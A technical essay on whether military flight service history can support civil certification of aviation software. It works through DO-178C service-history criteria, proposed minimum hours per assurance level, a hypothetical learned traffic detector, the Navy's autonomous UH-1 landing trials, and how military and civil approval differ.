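DO-178C lets an applicant offer product service history as an alternative way to meet some of its objectives. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the FAA, explains the idea using the previous edition, DO-178B. DO-178B defines service history as a period in which the software runs in a known environment and its successive failures are recorded, and because the period must be contiguous, an applicant can't leave out a month with many failures.

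Whether the authority accepts the record depends on six things:

- control over which version of the software flew
- how well users reported problems
- how stable and mature the software was
- how closely the earlier environment resembles the new one
- the actual error rate
- the effect of any modifications

Few applicants have used this route, because it is hard to show that a record is relevant and long enough. Ferrell and Ferrell report that a standards group discussed minimum periods for different levels of criticality but couldn't agree on any.

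In *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) tried to make the method more practical. They first wrote detailed questions for judging a record, but found that the answers would disqualify most records, except possibly at level D. They then proposed a simpler method that sets a minimum number of service hours for each level. The FAA paid for the research but did not adopt it as policy. The table compares their hours with those under the zero-failure rule.

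| DAL | Proposed service, more than | Failure rate that a clean record can't rule out | Usual target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | 10,000 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 100 hours | 3 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |

At each of these levels, the proposed record is 3,000 times too short to demonstrate the target. That may be acceptable for conventional software, because the proposal combines the record with other evidence about the system. But somebody has to measure a learned detector's ordinary errors, and a hundred hours would reveal little about them.

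### A traffic detector with 10,000 military hours

Suppose a learned traffic detector has flown 10,000 hours on military cargo aircraft, and its maker offers it for a civil cargo aircraft. It will warn the crew in daylight and good visibility. Engineers class a missed warning as major, so the detector needs level C. The figures below are invented.

| Hours removed from the record | Removed | Left |
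|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 |
| Night or cloud, which the civil approval won't cover | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Formation flying, or airspace with no other traffic | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Flights with no independent record of nearby aircraft | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The last deduction matters because a squadron's fault log may be empty because the detector worked or because nobody noticed its misses. Only an independent record, such as radar data, can show which is true.

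Even if all 10,000 hours passed without a failure, they would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 30 times the target for a major failure. Counting encounters is more useful. If the aircraft passes within range of another once every ten hours, the remaining 4,000 hours contain about 400 encounters, which the applicant can use to estimate how many aircraft the detector misses.

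#### If the model was retrained halfway

Now suppose the maker retrained the network after 5,000 hours, and the usable hours are spread evenly. Only 2,000 of them, with 200 encounters, belong to the version on offer. If that version missed four aircraft, its measured miss rate is 2%, but the 95% upper limit is about 4.5%. The record would support a maximum miss rate of 5%, but not one of 2%.

The earlier hours may still count as evidence for the parts that did not change, such as the camera, the processor and the software that displays the warning. If the aircraft stored the camera images, the maker may also be able to test the new network on any images it didn't use for retraining.

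#### What the applicant has to repeat

Mutuel and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new installations step by step. The applicant checks the product's version, its connections to other equipment, the functions in use, and the amount, frequency and range of the data it receives. The applicant also checks whether the new surroundings are harsher. For the detector, a different windscreen or a faster aircraft could change the images enough to make the military record weaker evidence.

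| Question | What the military record supports | What the civil applicant still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the equipment keep working? | Reliability of the same camera and processor | Test it for any harsher heat, cold or vibration |
| Does the network detect aircraft? | The miss rate in matching conditions | Test the missing conditions, such as busy airport approaches |
| Do crews respond in time? | How military crews used the warnings | Test with civil crews, procedures and displays |
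| Were the training data sound? | Very little | Review the images and labels against the requirements |
| How bad is a failure? | Examples of what happened | Assess the hazards on the civil aircraft |

Flight hours can't replace the review of training data. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a network they developed to find airport signs. They treated its training images as part of the software requirements and had reviewers check the images for accuracy and consistency. If a civil authority takes the same view, the maker of the traffic detector will have to provide its training images for review, however many hours the detector has flown.

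The record would also be weaker evidence if the product's role changed. Dmitriev and colleagues put their network at level D if it reads signs aloud to a pilot, level C if it can brake the aircraft and the pilot can override it, and level A or B if it guides an aircraft without a pilot. The military hours in the example came from crews who also looked out of the window, so they would be weak support for a later version that steers away from traffic by itself.

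### What field flights added to scripted tests

Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, examined whether ordinary military flight testing could justify letting a helicopter choose where to land. Their example was a UH-1 that Aurora Flight Sciences had automated for the US Navy's research office. The helicopter scanned the ground with a laser, used decision software that was programmed rather than learned to choose a clear and level spot, and landed with a safety pilot on board.

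The researchers sorted 21 past flights into two groups. The first six, in Virginia, followed a script. The test team placed cases on the ground as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing area to see whether the helicopter would break off its approach. The helicopter made 33 landings without a safety problem, and the researchers judged that it would have passed development testing.

The other 15 flights took place in the California desert, where nobody had cleared the brush from the landing areas. The first five prepared the system for its new surroundings, and the last ten directly supported a Marine exercise. The helicopter made 46 landings, including one in a dust cloud that hid the ground. But its software treated shrubs and tumbleweeds as obstacles and rejected places where the safety pilot could land. Marines had marked one landing point with sandbags, as they normally do for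 a pilot. The software classed the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot, so the safety pilot took over.

Senior officers who qualify Navy pilots reviewed the results and all agreed that the system could not make a pilot's decisions. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would not clear it for the mission, although none of its choices would have been unsafe. The assessment was a research exercise done after the flights, and the system was only ever a demonstrator.

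A civil authority might reach a different conclusion from the same flights. A helicopter that does not land has failed if Marines are waiting for water, but not landing may be the safe response when a civil operator has enough fuel to go elsewhere. A military record therefore has to describe what happened on each flight, because a verdict of "suitable" or "unsuitable" mixes safety with the needs of the mission.

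The desert flights were valuable for exposing situations that the designers hadn't considered, but they are much weaker evidence of how often landings would be dangerous. Even with 79 comparable landings and no dangerous one, the upper limit on the risk would be nearly 4% per landing. The safety pilot's interventions also make the software's own record harder to judge.

The researchers also suggest an argument that civil applicants could use. Navy and Marine pilots check a landing area's size, slope, wind and elevation, their escape route, and the engine power available. These checks could set limits on the software's choices, and the software would return to a known behaviour when it reached a limit. The authority could then approve the system based on what it will not do, without predicting every choice. The flights did not test the limits for elevation or power.

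### Why a military clearance does not bind a civil authority

A civil authority must itself find that a design meets the civil rules before issuing a type certificate. A military clearance is based on different criteria and covers a different use. It may also depend on an official accepting software that missed some of its required development work. Costello and Adams note that civil certification doesn't allow this. Two military aircraft could therefore hold the same kind of clearance even though only one met every software criterion.

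A civil authority that wanted to use the work behind a clearance would need to see:

- the criteria that applied, and how the programme tailored them
- every criterion the aircraft did not meet, with the reasons for accepting the risk
- the limits on crew, weather and airspace
- the exact version that the military approved, and all changes since
- the test reports and failure records, in enough detail to check the conclusions

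In the US, military acceptance counts towards civil certification in one limited case. The FAA can certify a former military aircraft in the restricted category, for special purposes such as firefighting, if it was built to military requirements and accepted by the armed forces. But operators generally can't carry passengers or goods for hire in such aircraft, so this route would not help an ordinary cargo airline.

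The FAA also let the automated UH-1 fly under an experimental certificate, on condition that a qualified helicopter pilot was always on board. The permission depended on the pilot, so it is weak evidence that the FAA trusted the software.

### Companies that work for both

Some companies have sought civil certification before or alongside military work. Reliable Robotics, which automates the Cessna Caravan, announced in 2023 that the FAA had accepted its certification plan. Like the FAA's issue papers, an accepted plan is not yet an approval. The company, which also works for the US Air Force, has described its system as free of machine learning, so its progress is not a precedent for neural networks. Merlin has sought civil certification for an automated pilot through New Zealand's aviation authority, and in 2024 it also won a contract from US Special Operations Command to adapt its system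 to the C-130J transport.

Daedalean began in civil aviation with the traffic detector it submitted to EASA and the FAA. In 2025 Destinus, a European maker of military drones, announced that it would buy the company. If Destinus uses the detector on its drones, civil assurance work on the detector will have preceded its military use.

Collins Aerospace has worked on learned functions for both defence and civil aviation. It monitored taxiing and collision-avoidance networks for DARPA, and it agreed a means of compliance with the FAA for its cruise-altitude network. These are different networks, and Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of the FAA agreement lists no military flight records among the material Collins first submitted. Experience probably did carry over, since Darren Cofer, who presented the DARPA work on monitors, is a co-author of that account.

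### Defence as a proving ground

Civil developers often lack real images, which military aircraft could collect. Dmitriev and colleagues found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they generated about 1,000 in a flight simulator, selected 500, and added about 50 real ones from sources such as YouTube videos. A fleet of military transports could record far more real images in a week, in whatever weather and light the aircraft encountered.

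Secrecy limits how much military data a civil authority can use. Images may reveal where an aircraft flew, and a list of the objects a network misses could help an enemy hide. A military office could send a summary instead, but the civil authority would have to trust conclusions it can't check. Even if FAA engineers gained access to the data, a foreign authority asked to recognise the FAA's approval might not. Domestic military transport flights are a better source than combat missions because their recordings are less sensitive and their conditions are closer to civil flying.

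Frequent updates also split the service record between versions. A fleet of 50 aircraft that each fly 20 hours a month logs 1,000 hours a month. If the network changes every month, no version gets more than 1,000 hours, however long the fleet stays in service. The programme could keep one version unchanged on some of its aircraft to build up hours for civil credit, but their crews would go without the improvements.

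The armed forces can fly machine learning systems early because they tolerate more losses, but this tolerance can also distort their safety records. Military testers who expect to lose some drones may treat a crash as an acceptable result, whereas a civil applicant has to count it as a failure and explain it. Crews on a dangerous mission may also have little reason to report that a detector missed a glider.

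Military service is therefore most useful for discovering faults and collecting data, and much less useful for proving that a failure is rare. To earn civil credit as well, the programme has to plan for it before the first flight, because information that isn't recorded at the time can't be recovered later. Mutuel and colleagues recommend designing the equipment to record the conditions of each failure and the operating time since the last restart. For a learned detector, the contract should also require stored images, an independent record of nearby traffic, the version number on every flight, and permission for a civil authority to inspect these records.
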